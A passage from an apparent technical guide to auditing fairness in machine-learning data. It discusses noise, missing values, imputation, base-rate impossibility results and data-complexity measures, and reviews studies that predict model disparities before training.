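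In the lender's table, the difference between the groups comes entirely from noise, which is 10% in A and 40% in B. A million more applicants or a neural network wouldn't change it, but a record of past rent payments might. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without extra information or added bias or variance. The lender could, for instance, reverse the steady-job entry for a random 37.5% of group A. The model would then recognise 60% of good borrowers in both groups, but this wouldn't help anyone in B.

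Differences in noise and variance can also cancel out. If A has 20% noise and no variance, and B has 10% noise and 10% variance, both groups have an error of 20%. Collecting more records from B would remove the variance and create a difference of 10 points, even though it would make the model better for B and no worse for A. An auditor who looks only at the size of the difference would count this as a failure.

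The parts are harder to measure than to define. Variance is the easiest, because an auditor can retrain a small trial model on resampled data and see how much its predictions change. Noise has no reliable general estimator. In the Adult income data, one method put the noise for men between 10% and 19%, and another put it between 0.1% and 4%. Both methods estimated more noise in men's incomes than in women's, which suggests that the direction of such a comparison is more reliable than the numbers.

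It can be more practical to look for parts of the data where the features seem to predict less well for one group. Among executives and managers in the same data, a model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that splitting managerial jobs into finer categories could help, but they didn't test this.

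### How error falls with more records

Variance shrinks as records accumulate, and an auditor would like to know how fast. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose that a group's error follows

error ≈ *σ*² / *n*_g^*p* + *τ*² / *n*^*q* + *δ*,

where *n*_g is the number of records from the group and *n* is the total. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group itself, and the second what it can learn from anyone. The floor *δ* is the error that no amount of similar data will remove. In the lender's table, the floor is 10% for A and 40% for B.

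If *σ*² = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 10%, and we ignore the second term, the group's error is 30% with 100 records, 20% with 400 and 15% with 1,600. Halving the removable part of the error takes four times as many records, so an extra record reduces error much more for a small group than for a large one.

If all groups share the same *σ* and *p*, the way to divide a fixed budget that minimises error across the whole population is to give small groups more than their population share. For example, when *p* = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the records. Even a team that cares only about overall accuracy therefore has a reason to oversample small groups.

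Giving a group's existing records more weight is a poor substitute for collecting more of them. If a group makes up 20% of the population and 2% of the data, each of its records needs a weight of 10 to restore the balance. The weighting corrects the average, but any oddity in those few records also counts ten times.

The formula is an assumption about typical behaviour, which Rolf and colleagues checked on five datasets. The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the groups often had different exponents, which violates a condition of the result on oversampling. How much one group's data helped another also varied. For photographs of skin lesions, the fit suggested that images from people under 55 barely improved accuracy on older patients, while images from older patients improved accuracy on the younger group. In the Adult data, the fitted exponent for women's own records was 0.018,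 so ten times as many of these records would shrink the first term by only 4%.

Individual estimates are unreliable because very different curves can fit the same points. For reviews of fantasy books, the estimated floor was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72 on a rating scale from 1 to 5. The data were consistent with both a permanent floor and an extremely slow decline, which would lead to opposite decisions about collecting more data. When the researchers planned a collection of 40,000 reviews from each of ten small pilot samples, the recommended share of history books ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

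*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tries to predict when a group's share of the training data will matter. Its hypothesis is that the effect of this share is related to how separable the groups are in a model's internal representation of the data. The hypothesis, proved under certain assumptions, matched results across several datasets and models. The paper warns that separability estimates from small samples can be wrong, and that people could misuse them to justify not investing in data about marginalised groups.

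### Testing on complete rows

An auditor who estimates error rates from complete rows may be using rows that don't represent each group. Suppose a trial model is wrong about 10% of salaried applicants in group B and 40% of self-employed ones. There are 100 of each, but only 90 of the salaried and 30 of the self-employed have complete rows. The model makes 21 errors on those 120 rows, or 17.5%. If everyone's details were known, it would make 50 errors on 200 people, or 25%. If group A's error rate is 17.5% either way, the two groups look equal on complete rows, but B's error rate is actually 7.5 points higher.

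Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, study a correction that weights each complete row by 1 divided by its probability of being complete. The 90 salaried rows then count as 100, the 30 self-employed rows also count as 100, and the estimate returns to 25%. Whether an auditor can do this depends on why the values are missing:

- If they are missing completely at random, complete rows are representative and need no weights.
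- If they are missing at random, the chance of a missing value depends only on recorded facts, such as employment type here. The auditor can estimate the weights from the data.
- If they are missing not at random, the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when people with low incomes leave the income box empty. The auditor can't estimate the weights without further assumptions.

*Fairness without Imputation* describes most real cases as the last kind.

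Missing values bias the comparison when, within a group, the people with missing values are easier or harder to predict than the rest. A higher rate of missing values in one group doesn't bias it by itself. If B loses 30% of its rows purely by chance and A loses 5%, the remaining rows still represent each group, though B's error rate becomes less certain.

Zhang and Long prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated difference. One part of the limit depends on how far the weighted rows still differ from the full population, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. The other part is sampling error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of complete rows, so most of it usually comes from the smaller group. The limit can be loose. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, it placed the true difference in accuracy, which was about 13 points, between 0 and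 25.

They also deleted values from the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, so that they could check their estimates against the true difference in accuracy between men and women. Without weights, the estimate was off by 1.2 points on average when values were missing completely at random and by 5.3 points when they were missing not at random. Weights from a logistic regression barely reduced the 5.3-point error. Weights from a support vector machine, a standard method, made the estimate much worse when values were missing at random, raising the average error from 1.5 points to 46.5.

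Training data can lack outcomes as well as features. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses causal graphs, diagrams of what influences what, to work out which quantities an analyst can still recover from such data. It concludes that many fairness algorithms assume uncensored training data, and that this assumption is mostly false in practice.

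### Filling in values before choosing a model

Imputation keeps people in the table, but the filled-in values may be less accurate for one group. Suppose incomes average $50,000 in A and $30,000 in B, and 80% of the missing incomes belong to A. The single value with the smallest average squared error is $46,000, which is $4,000 below A's mean and $16,000 above B's. *Fairness without Imputation* shows that the difference in squared error between the groups is

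|(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ)² + (*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ)|,

where *p* is each group's share of the missing values, *m* its mean and *v* its variance. This holds when values are missing completely at random within each group and the engineer fills them all with one constant. An auditor can estimate each part before training. Separate means for each group would remove the first part, where the law allows an engineer to use them.

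A model that is fair in training can also become unfair in use. If its developer keeps the training mean secret for privacy reasons, a hospital or bank using the model must fill in missing values with its own mean. The disparity can then be larger in use than in training, by an amount that depends on how often values are missing and how much the two imputed values differ.

One theorem shows that no imputation method is fair for every later model. The proof constructs a dataset and two types of model such that any imputation that permits a fair and accurate model of the first type rules one out for the second. An auditor therefore can't certify an imputation step without knowing what kind of model will follow. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

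Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, show that filling in missing values (imputation) can remove information that no choice of model can recover. For example, in surveys about drinking, people with alcoholism are more likely to leave answers blank because of the stigma, and replacing a blank with an ordinary answer removes that clue. For any number *a* below one third, there is a dataset on which imputation lowers the best accuracy achievable under a fairness constraint by at least *a*, however much data the team has.

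This is also a worst case, and it applies only when the filled-in value looks like a real answer. A special value that marks the blank would preserve the clue, and so would an extra column recording which values were missing. The extra column is the simplest remedy that Feng and colleagues propose.

### When base rates differ

The conflict between fairness measures described in the first section extends to the false positive rate, the share of truly negative people whom a model wrongly marks positive. In that section's invented example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates were 20% and 5%. They had to differ, because the model was equally good in both groups on the other two measures in this formula:

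false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of positive cases recognised.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied this reasoning to the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants were more often wrongly rated as high risk. Chouldechova showed that this disparity follows when a score has equal predictive value in both groups but the groups' reoffending rates differ. This accounts for the disparity mathematically, but does not establish whether it is acceptable to punish people on the basis of such scores. The analysis also treats the recorded rates as accurate, although reoffending data generally record arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime.

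Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probability scores. They show that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 70% turn out positive. The second is that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that truly negative people do too.

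The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *b*. If positive people average *x* and negative people average *y* in both groups, then

*b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

The same *x* and *y* can satisfy this for two different base rates only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument holds however the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of judges as much as to an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

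How badly the measures will conflict depends on accuracy as well as base rates. If the invented model's precision rose from 80% to 95% in both groups, and it still recognised 80% of positive cases, the difference in false positive rates would fall from 15 points to about 3. Better features can therefore reduce this conflict, just as they reduce noise. They won't remove the demographic parity difference, because even a perfect model would select 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

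Base rates also affect how stable fairness measures are. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) generated all 553,270,671 possible sets of results for 56 people in two groups. Equal opportunity and predictive parity were more sensitive to imbalanced labels than a comparison of overall accuracy was. Treating every set of results as equally likely is unrealistic, but the problem is clear when each group has only one person with a positive label. A model then recognises either 0% or 100% of the positives in each group, so changing the prediction for one of these two people moves the equal opportunity difference by 100 percentage points.

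## Comparing how hard the task is for each group

A complexity audit can find the kind of problem hidden in the lender's steady-job table, where repayment was harder to predict for group B. It takes four steps:

1. Put every feature on a common scale, using the whole training table.
2. Split the table by subgroup.
3. Compute the same measure of difficulty on each part.
4. Subtract one result from the other to get the complexity gap.

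How hard the task appears for each group depends heavily on the measure chosen in step 3. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes 22 measures and provides them in a free R package. *problexity* (2022) presents a similar Python library.

### Six measures of difficulty

Some of the measures use a distance between two people. Lorena and colleagues use the Gower distance, which scores each feature from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of people in the subgroup, and the two classes are the favourable and unfavourable labels.

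- N1 is the share of people on the boundary between the classes. The auditor joins everyone into a single network using the shortest possible total length of links (a minimum spanning tree). N1 = people with a link to someone of the opposite class / *n*.
- N3 is the error rate of a model that copies the label of the nearest neighbour. N3 = people whose nearest neighbour has the opposite label / *n*.
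- L2 is the error rate of the best-fitting straight-line classifier on the data used to fit it. L2 = people on the wrong side of the line / *n*.
- L3 tests the same line on artificial people, each a random blend of two real people with the same label. L3 = artificial people on the wrong side / all artificial people. It is high if one class bulges into the other's territory.
- Network density starts by linking all pairs of people whose distance is below 0.15, then deletes links between people with opposite labels. If *E* links remain, density = 1 − 2*E* / (*n*(*n* − 1)). Despite the name, a high value means a sparse network and a harder task.
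- C2 measures class imbalance. For two classes and a base rate *b*, C2 = 1 − 2*b*(1 − *b*) / (*b*² + (1 − *b*)²). It is 0 when *b* is 50% and approaches 1 as either label becomes rare.

Suppose a lender knows only the incomes of six past applicants from each group and whether they repaid. In group A, those earning $20,000, $22,000 and $25,000 defaulted, and those earning $38,000, $40,000 and $43,000 repaid. In group B, those earning $20,000, $24,000 and $33,000 defaulted, and those earning $31,000, $40,000 and $43,000 repaid. With income as the only feature, a straight-line classifier is a cut-off, which we can set at $27,500.

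| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| N3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| L2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| L3 (average) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Density | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the measures rate group B as harder. C2 can't, because it uses only the labels and half of each group repaid.

A gap alone doesn't explain why one group is harder. Lorena and colleagues note that N1 rises when a dataset contains wrong labels, so a high value for one group may mean that more of its labels are wrong. N1 can also be high when a simple line separates the classes perfectly, if people near the line are closer to people in the other class than to the rest of their own. For such reasons, they recommend reading several measures together and treating each as an estimate.

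### Comparing groups on three datasets

Amir Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, used a complexity audit to decide whether to give a model a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, as an input. Their measure, N2, is the sum of each person's distance to the nearest neighbour with the same label, divided by the sum of each person's distance to the nearest neighbour with the opposite label. Lower values mean an easier task.

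They also compared the groups' features directly, because two groups can be equally easy to classify and still need different models. In their invented hiring example, university grades distinguish qualified women from unqualified ones, while years of experience do so for men. A straight line separates qualified from unqualified applicants perfectly within each group, so L2 is zero for both. But most applicants are men, and a single line fitted to everyone classifies 97% of men correctly but only 64% of women. A complexity audit based on L2 would not detect this disparity.

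Amir Haeri and Zweig used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to catch such cases. For each feature, the test finds the largest gap between the two groups in the share of people who fall below the same value. They ran it separately for people with positive and negative labels. They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with and without the sensitive attribute, and compared the two versions on four fairness measures.

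| | COMPAS | Adult income | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3,175 African American defendants | 21,790 men | 4,371 customers aged 25 to 65 |
| Group 2 | 2,997 other defendants | 10,771 women | 150 younger or older customers |
| Features that differ among positive cases (p ≤ 0.01) | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 15 |
| N2 in group 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| N2 in group 2 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
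| Effect of using the attribute | Fairer on three measures | Fairer on all four | Slightly less fair on all four |

The researchers conclude that the tests gave useful hints, since the attribute helped on the two datasets where the groups differed most. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the difference in N2 was statistically significant on all three datasets, so by that test the attribute should have helped on the bank data too. Amir Haeri and Zweig note that the bank data had the smallest gap, but it was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the other two. The order of the gaps also depends on how N2 is scaled. Lorena and colleagues define N2 as the same ratio divided by one plus the ratio, which keeps it between 0 and 1. On that scale, the gaps are all about 0.03 to 0.04, and COMPAS goes from the largest gap to the smallest.

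The significance levels are also hard to interpret. Amir Haeri and Zweig drew 30 random subsamples from each group, computed N2 on each, and compared the averages with a t-test. Drawing 120 subsamples would roughly double the test statistic without adding any people to the data. Sample size also distorts the feature comparison. Only about 44 of the 150 younger or older bank customers had positive labels, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 21 percentage points or more, compared with about 4 points for the Adult data. The bank groups may have seemed similar because one was so small.

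### From synthetic data to 30 real datasets

Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) tested the idea on many more datasets in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*. They generated 73 synthetic datasets that imitate historical, measurement and representation bias, and trained three types of classifier on them. They counted a complexity gap above 0.1 as large and a model with a disparity above 0.1 as unfair.

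They then used association rule mining, a technique that shops use to find products that customers often buy together. Here a rule has the form "if the C2 gap is large, the model violates demographic parity". Such rules usually come with three scores:

- Support is the share of all datasets that have both a large gap and an unfair model.
- Confidence is the share of datasets with a large gap that have an unfair model.
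- Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all datasets that have an unfair model. A lift of 1 means that the gap tells the auditor nothing.

The researchers derived 24 rules from synthetic data and checked their findings on 30 real datasets, using rules for C2, N1, L3 and density. This is a much better test than scoring rules on the data that produced them.

An auditor mainly wants to know how many unfair models a check would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. The published scores can be turned back into counts. For C2 and logistic regression, they are:

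| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair, large C2 gap | 16 | 12 |
| Unfair, small C2 gap (missed) | 4 | 3 |
| Fair, large C2 gap (false alarm) | 2 | 6 |
| Fair, small C2 gap | 8 | 9 |

For demographic parity, the check gives the right answer on 24 of the 30 datasets, four more than an auditor would get by always predicting unfairness. It misses four of the 20 unfair models and raises a false alarm for two of the ten fair ones. With only ten fair models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

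For equal opportunity, it is right on 21 datasets, compared with 15 for an auditor who always predicted unfairness. It still misses a fifth of the unfair models and now raises a false alarm for 40% of the fair ones. If the datasets are independent and C2 has no connection with equal opportunity, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. For demographic parity, the figure is about 0.4%.

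Both rules have a lift of 1.33, so lift alone doesn't distinguish them. Confidence is higher for demographic parity (89%) than for equal opportunity (67%), partly because violations of demographic parity were more common to begin with.

### What C2 adds to base rates

C2 depends only on a subgroup's base rate, and the formula in the first section links base rates to demographic parity. If a model recognises positive cases about equally well in both groups, with equal precision, the ratio of the groups' approval rates is about equal to the ratio of their base rates. The rule for demographic parity therefore follows almost entirely from arithmetic, and it provides little evidence that models treat a group worse because its cases are harder to classify.

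An auditor would lose less information by comparing the groups' base rates directly than by comparing C2. C2 measures how uneven the labels are, not which label is rarer, so it is about 0.28 for a base rate of either 30% or 70%. It is also much more sensitive to differences between low base rates than to differences near 50%.

| Base rate in A | Base rate in B | Difference in base rates | C2 gap | Above 0.1? |
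|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0 | No |
| 53.2% | 38.2% | 15 points | 0.097 | No |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.08 | No |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 0.12 | Yes |

The second row uses the base rates for COMPAS in Amir Haeri and Zweig's data. With those rates, a perfectly accurate model would have a demographic parity difference of 15 points, and C2 would come just short of giving a warning. Their other two datasets would easily trigger a warning, with C2 gaps of 0.49 for Adult income and 0.47 for bank marketing.

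Different base rates can lead a model to violate equal opportunity by recognising a smaller share of positive cases in one group, though they don't make this unavoidable. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B repay their loans, and income separates payers from defaulters equally well in both groups. Among payers, 40% have high incomes, 40% middle and 20% low. Among defaulters, the shares are 5%, 35% and 60%. A middle-income applicant then has a 53% chance of repaying in A and a 22% chance in B. A model that uses group membership and approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay will accept high-income applicants from both groups but middle-income applicants only from A. It will therefore approve 80% of the applicants who would repay in A and 40% of those in B.

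In this example, the C2 gap of 0.53 correctly predicts the disparity, even though income is equally informative about payers and defaulters in both groups. In the steady-job table, C2 misses the 30-point disparity, but L2 detects it with a gap of 0.30.

Brzezinski and colleagues also found that class imbalance alone can make predictive parity easier to satisfy. An association between C2 and such a measure may therefore come partly from how the measure responds to imbalance. Lorena and colleagues recommend reading C2 together with N1, because imbalance does more harm when the classes also overlap.

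### How rare labels make a group look easy

N3 and density also depend on base rates, as C2 does. If the features are useless, the nearest neighbour has the wrong label with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the group's base rate. N3 is then 50% for a group with a base rate of 50%, and 18% for a group with a base rate of 10%. The second group looks much easier, although the features don't help identify the positive cases in either group. Density also makes the second group look easier, because a random pair of people is more likely to share a label when one label is rare.

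This may explain an odd result in the Adult data. Amir Haeri and Zweig found lower N2 for women than for men, which suggests that women's incomes are easier to predict. An auditor relying on that gap alone would expect worse predictions for men, but the model described in the previous section missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Only 10.9% of the women had high incomes, compared with 30.5% of the men.

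A simple remedy is to compute N3 for positive cases alone. Lorena and colleagues note that many of their measures can be adapted to score individual records, so an auditor can calculate how often a truly positive person's nearest neighbour is negative. If the features are uninformative, the nearest neighbour is negative 50% of the time at a base rate of 50%, and 90% of the time at a base rate of 10%. This version of N3 is also closer to what equal opportunity measures.

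### Small subgroups can look different by construction

If everyone above a certain income repays and everyone below it defaults in both groups, only two people in each group, one on each side of the cut-off, are linked to someone of the opposite class. N1 is therefore 2/*n* for a group of *n* people, which is 0.002 for a group of 1,000 and 0.13 for a group of 15. The complexity gap exceeds 0.1 even though the same rule separates the classes perfectly in both groups. With more features, N1 falls more slowly as records accumulate, so a difference in size alone can produce a gap even when the groups are much larger.

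L2 errs in the opposite direction. With ten numerical features, a linear classifier can almost always separate 11 people perfectly, whatever their labels. A tiny subgroup can therefore look harder than everyone else on N1 and easier on L2.

Group size may have misled the audit in one case with synthetic data. When Suárez Ferreira and colleagues only undersampled a group, complexity gaps rose but the models' disparities mostly stayed within the fair range, so an auditor who took the gaps as warnings would have raised false alarms. Undersampling leaves fewer people in the table without changing how the features relate to the outcome.

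Some of the real datasets were also small, with sizes ranging from 70 to 60,420 rows. If the smallest had two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference in their base rates would be up to 0.23, more than twice the 0.1 threshold. A chance difference in base rates can create both a C2 gap and a demographic parity difference in the model. The rule would then count as a success even if the groups had identical base rates in the wider population.

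Scaling can create a false gap too. The Gower distance usually divides a difference in income by the range of incomes in the data. If the auditor scales each group separately, and incomes span $20,000 in one group and $180,000 in the other, a $10,000 difference counts as 0.5 in the first and 0.06 in the second. This especially affects measures with a fixed cut-off, such as density, which uses 0.15. Lorena and colleagues acknowledge that other cut-offs may suit some datasets better.

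To control for group size, an auditor can repeatedly draw random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and compare their average result with the smaller group's. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly shuffle group membership among people with the same label, which preserves each group's size and base rate, and recompute the gap several hundred times. If the real gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, there is little reason to act on it. This test doesn't work for C2, which is the same after every shuffle.

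### Difficulty also depends on the model

A task that is hard for a linear classifier can be easy for a neural network. Some linearity measures therefore depend on the classifier used to compute them (*A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability*, 2021). In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) tested how far difficulty depends on the model. They trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, to separate pairs of broad categories such as flowers and aquatic mammals.

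The rankings of category pairs by difficulty were positively correlated between models, so difficulty depends partly on the data, but some of the correlations were weak. A measure based on the data alone, the distance between the average images of two categories, explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. That measure is crude, and images are unlike tables of loan applicants, so N1 or N3 might do better on such tables. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that one number will suit every model.

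Bell and Sagun estimate the disparity in difficulty by training a separate model of the intended type on each group and comparing test accuracy. They keep the groups the same size and, where possible, give them the same mix of labels. They then train one model on all the groups together and measure the observed disparity. If the ratio of observed to estimated disparity is above 1, joint training has widened the difference. The ratio was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a common image network, so an estimated disparity of 10 points would typically become about 12. For LeNet, a simpler network, it was 0.84, which would turn 10 points into about 8. LeNet was also less accurate overall, and may have narrowed the difference by doing badly on both groups.

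The researchers found similar effects between groups of people. They trained ResNet-18 to predict people's ages from FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces, and gave every racial group the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages. Joint training still left people whom annotators had labelled Black further behind most other groups than separate training had suggested. For people labelled White, joint training made every difference smaller than expected. An auditor who trained one model per group would have learned that the task was harder for some groups, but would have misjudged the size of the differences.

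### Replications and newer measures

The closest thing to a replication is *Can Data Complexity Measures Detect Pre-Training Bias in Machine Learning?* (Leal, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), which measured complexity by sex and race in a synthetic dataset of 11,000 psychiatric patients, and by sex in a real dataset of 583 people tested for liver disease. In the synthetic dataset, the data for women and non-White patients scored as more complex than the data for men and White patients. In the liver dataset, the data for women scored higher on the linearity and neighbourhood measures, while the data for men scored about 1% higher on measures of how well individual features separate the classes.

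Leal and colleagues see this as preliminary support for complexity as an early sign of bias. But they compared complexity only with other measures of the data and trained no models, so they couldn't test whether groups with higher complexity would get worse predictions. In the synthetic data, the share of patients with each diagnosis differed by 19 points between men and women, which could itself affect several complexity scores. The liver data included 142 women and 441 men, and the researchers don't report adjusting for group size. They also combined each family of measures into one score by adding its mean, maximum and standard deviation, so a group can score higher merely because its values vary more from one measure to another.

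An older approach compares how many records each group needs. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (2019) divided the Adult data into four subgroups by sex and race, and ranked them by Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. The paper reports that some subgroups are harder than others for linear models to learn. Because the measure uses random labels, it can't show whether the real labels are noisier in one group.

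Some newer work does not use geometric measures of difficulty. *DispaRisk* assesses the risk of disparities by measuring usable information, which is the information that a particular family of models can extract from the data. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) offers an early warning by measuring how strongly a sensitive attribute and an outcome depend on each other, and adds noise to protect people's privacy. Without the noise, such a measure would be zero for the steady-job table, as C2 is.

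## Experiments on predicting model disparities from data

Most experiments on early audits make comparisons within a single dataset, unlike the test of complexity gaps, which used 30. Researchers make many altered copies of the dataset, and for each copy they compute a measure from the data, train a model, and record the model's disparity.

Most auditors need to know whether a measure of the data predicts model disparities across different datasets, and correlations among samples of a single dataset do not test this. Suppose the base rates of two groups differ by about 20 points in a bank's records and by about 2 points in a hospital's, and a model is trained on each of 50 random samples from each dataset. In the bank's samples, the difference in base rates ranges from 19 to 21 points and the models' demographic parity difference from 17 to 23, with no correlation between the two. In the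 hospital's samples, the ranges are 1 to 3 points and 0 to 5, again with no correlation. The difference in base rates still correctly predicts that the bank's models will have the larger disparity.

Conversely, the measure can track disparities perfectly within each of two datasets but still rank the datasets wrongly. This can happen if one team's model doubles any difference in the labels and another team's model halves it.

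An auditor with one new table and no model needs a prediction that works across datasets. A team that retrains the same model every month can use a prediction that works only within one dataset, because the team has past values for comparison.

### Differences in labels and in approvals

Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, studied eight pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute, such as German credit records by age. For each pair, they did the following:

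1. They shuffled the rows and put 75% into the training data and 25% into the test data.
2. They computed the difference in base rates and the disparate impact ratio from the training labels.
3. They trained four types of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple models.
4. They computed the same two measures from the models' predictions.

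The researchers ran 50 repetitions for each pair and model, for a total of 1,600 evaluation cycles. They then computed rank correlations between the data-side measure and the model's disparity. A correlation of 1 means that both put the 50 repetitions in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite.

Large training samples from one dataset barely differ, so the researchers also trained models on 60% of the training rows. With these smaller samples, the correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.71. They were statistically significant in 15 of 32 cases for each measure, all from the German credit data, COMPAS, or Adult income by race.

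The difference in base rates had a median correlation of 0.21 with the model disparity, which is of little practical use. If the values are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who compares two samples and picks the one with the larger difference in base rates will pick the one with the larger model disparity about 57% of the time. At the highest correlation, from logistic regression on COMPAS by race, the auditor will do so about 76% of the time.

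With the full training data, the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.41, and three quarters were negative. Shome and colleagues suggest that models with enough data can get around some of the bias in it. A simpler explanation is the way they split the data. If base rates differ by 20 points in the whole dataset and by 21 points in the training part, they must differ by about 17 points in the test part. A model that learns much the same rule from every split will therefore tend to show a smaller disparity on the test data when the training difference is larger, which alone would produce negative correlations.

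A low correlation within a dataset also does not indicate how large the disparity is. For Adult income by sex, none of the correlations with 60% samples was significant, although the base rates of men and women differ by about 20 points. The difference is large in every sample, so it cannot explain why one sample's model is slightly worse than another's.

When the researchers also varied the number of features, correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.30 with no consistent pattern. This is expected, because both data-side measures use only labels and group membership. If a lender adds a postcode column, for example, its model may approve different people, but the difference in base rates stays the same.

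Shome and colleagues propose using data-side measures to detect drift, or changes over time in the data a system receives. They partly acknowledge that random samples of an old dataset imitate drift poorly. The link between data measures and model disparities might be stronger in practice, since a real change in the population could shift base rates much more than random sampling does and would also affect the people the model is later used on.

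### When the labels look fair

Shome and colleagues interpret their results by assuming that a model can't be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. The steady-job table showed that this assumption fails for errors. It can also fail for approvals, even though the two data-side measures use the labels directly.

Suppose 60% of applicants repaid in each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group has a high income. In A, 90% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants repaid. In B, 60% repaid at both income levels. A model that uses group and income to approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay will approve half of A and all of B. The demographic parity difference is 50 points, even though the base rates are equal.

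Models can also widen a difference already in the data. Vasquez, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *Ex-Ante Assessment of Discrimination in Dataset*, trained four types of model on the Adult data, where base rates for men and women differ by about 20 points. The demographic parity difference was 35 points for logistic regression, 33 for a random forest and 38 for a support vector machine. Only a nearest-neighbour model stayed close to 20. On COMPAS, where base rates by race differ by roughly 15 points, all four models had differences of 19 to 21 points.

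Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza ran a broader test in *Bias Propagation in Health AI*. They trained three types of model on four health datasets, including the synthetic psychiatric records that Leal and colleagues used. They also deleted rows from each training set to make two altered versions, one in which they tried to equalise the groups' sizes and labels, and one in which they made the imbalances much worse. The table gives differences between groups in percentage points, calculated from their results.

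| Data and attribute | Difference in labels, original data | Accuracy gap, original data | Accuracy gap, balanced data | Accuracy gap, distorted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, sex | 29.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis, sex | 19.5 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 22.2 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis, race | 9.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| Brain tumours, sex | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Brain tumours, race | 19.9 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 6.3 |
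| Diabetes, sex | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 30.3 |
| Diabetes, age | 14.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Balancing brought the difference in labels to nearly zero in five of the seven rows. The accuracy gaps in those rows were still between 2.3 and 16.2 points, so low disparity on the data-side measures did not mean equal accuracy. Some of these gaps may come from a lack of data, because balancing removed many records. It cut the brain tumour training set from 670 patients to about 93.

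Across the seven rows for the original data, which cover four datasets, the rank correlation between the difference in labels and the accuracy gap is 0.68. That is encouraging, but seven rows are too few to rule out chance. The correlation also does not show which group does worse. In the heart data, the models were more accurate for women, the group that the researchers treated as disadvantaged.

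Distorting the diabetes data harmed both women and men, but an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the harm to men. The researchers deleted 85% of the women without diabetes and 85% of the men with it, along with some other rows. Accuracy for women fell from 86% to 53%, while accuracy for men stayed at about 83%. But the F1 score for men, which combines precision with the share of positive cases recognised, fell from 0.159 to 0.008. The models had almost stopped finding diabetes in men, which hardly affected accuracy because most men don't have the disease.

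### Balance between groups

A still simpler approach uses only group sizes, not labels. In *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022) resampled five datasets to change the proportions of men and women. They made 100 random versions of each dataset at each of nine levels of imbalance, or 4,500 tables in total. They then trained a logistic regression on each table and compared its disparities with four measures of balance.

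Disparities were generally highest when one sex was very rare. The researchers suggest treating a dataset as risky if its balance falls below any of these tentative thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold | Smaller group's share at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon index | 0.5 | 11.0% |
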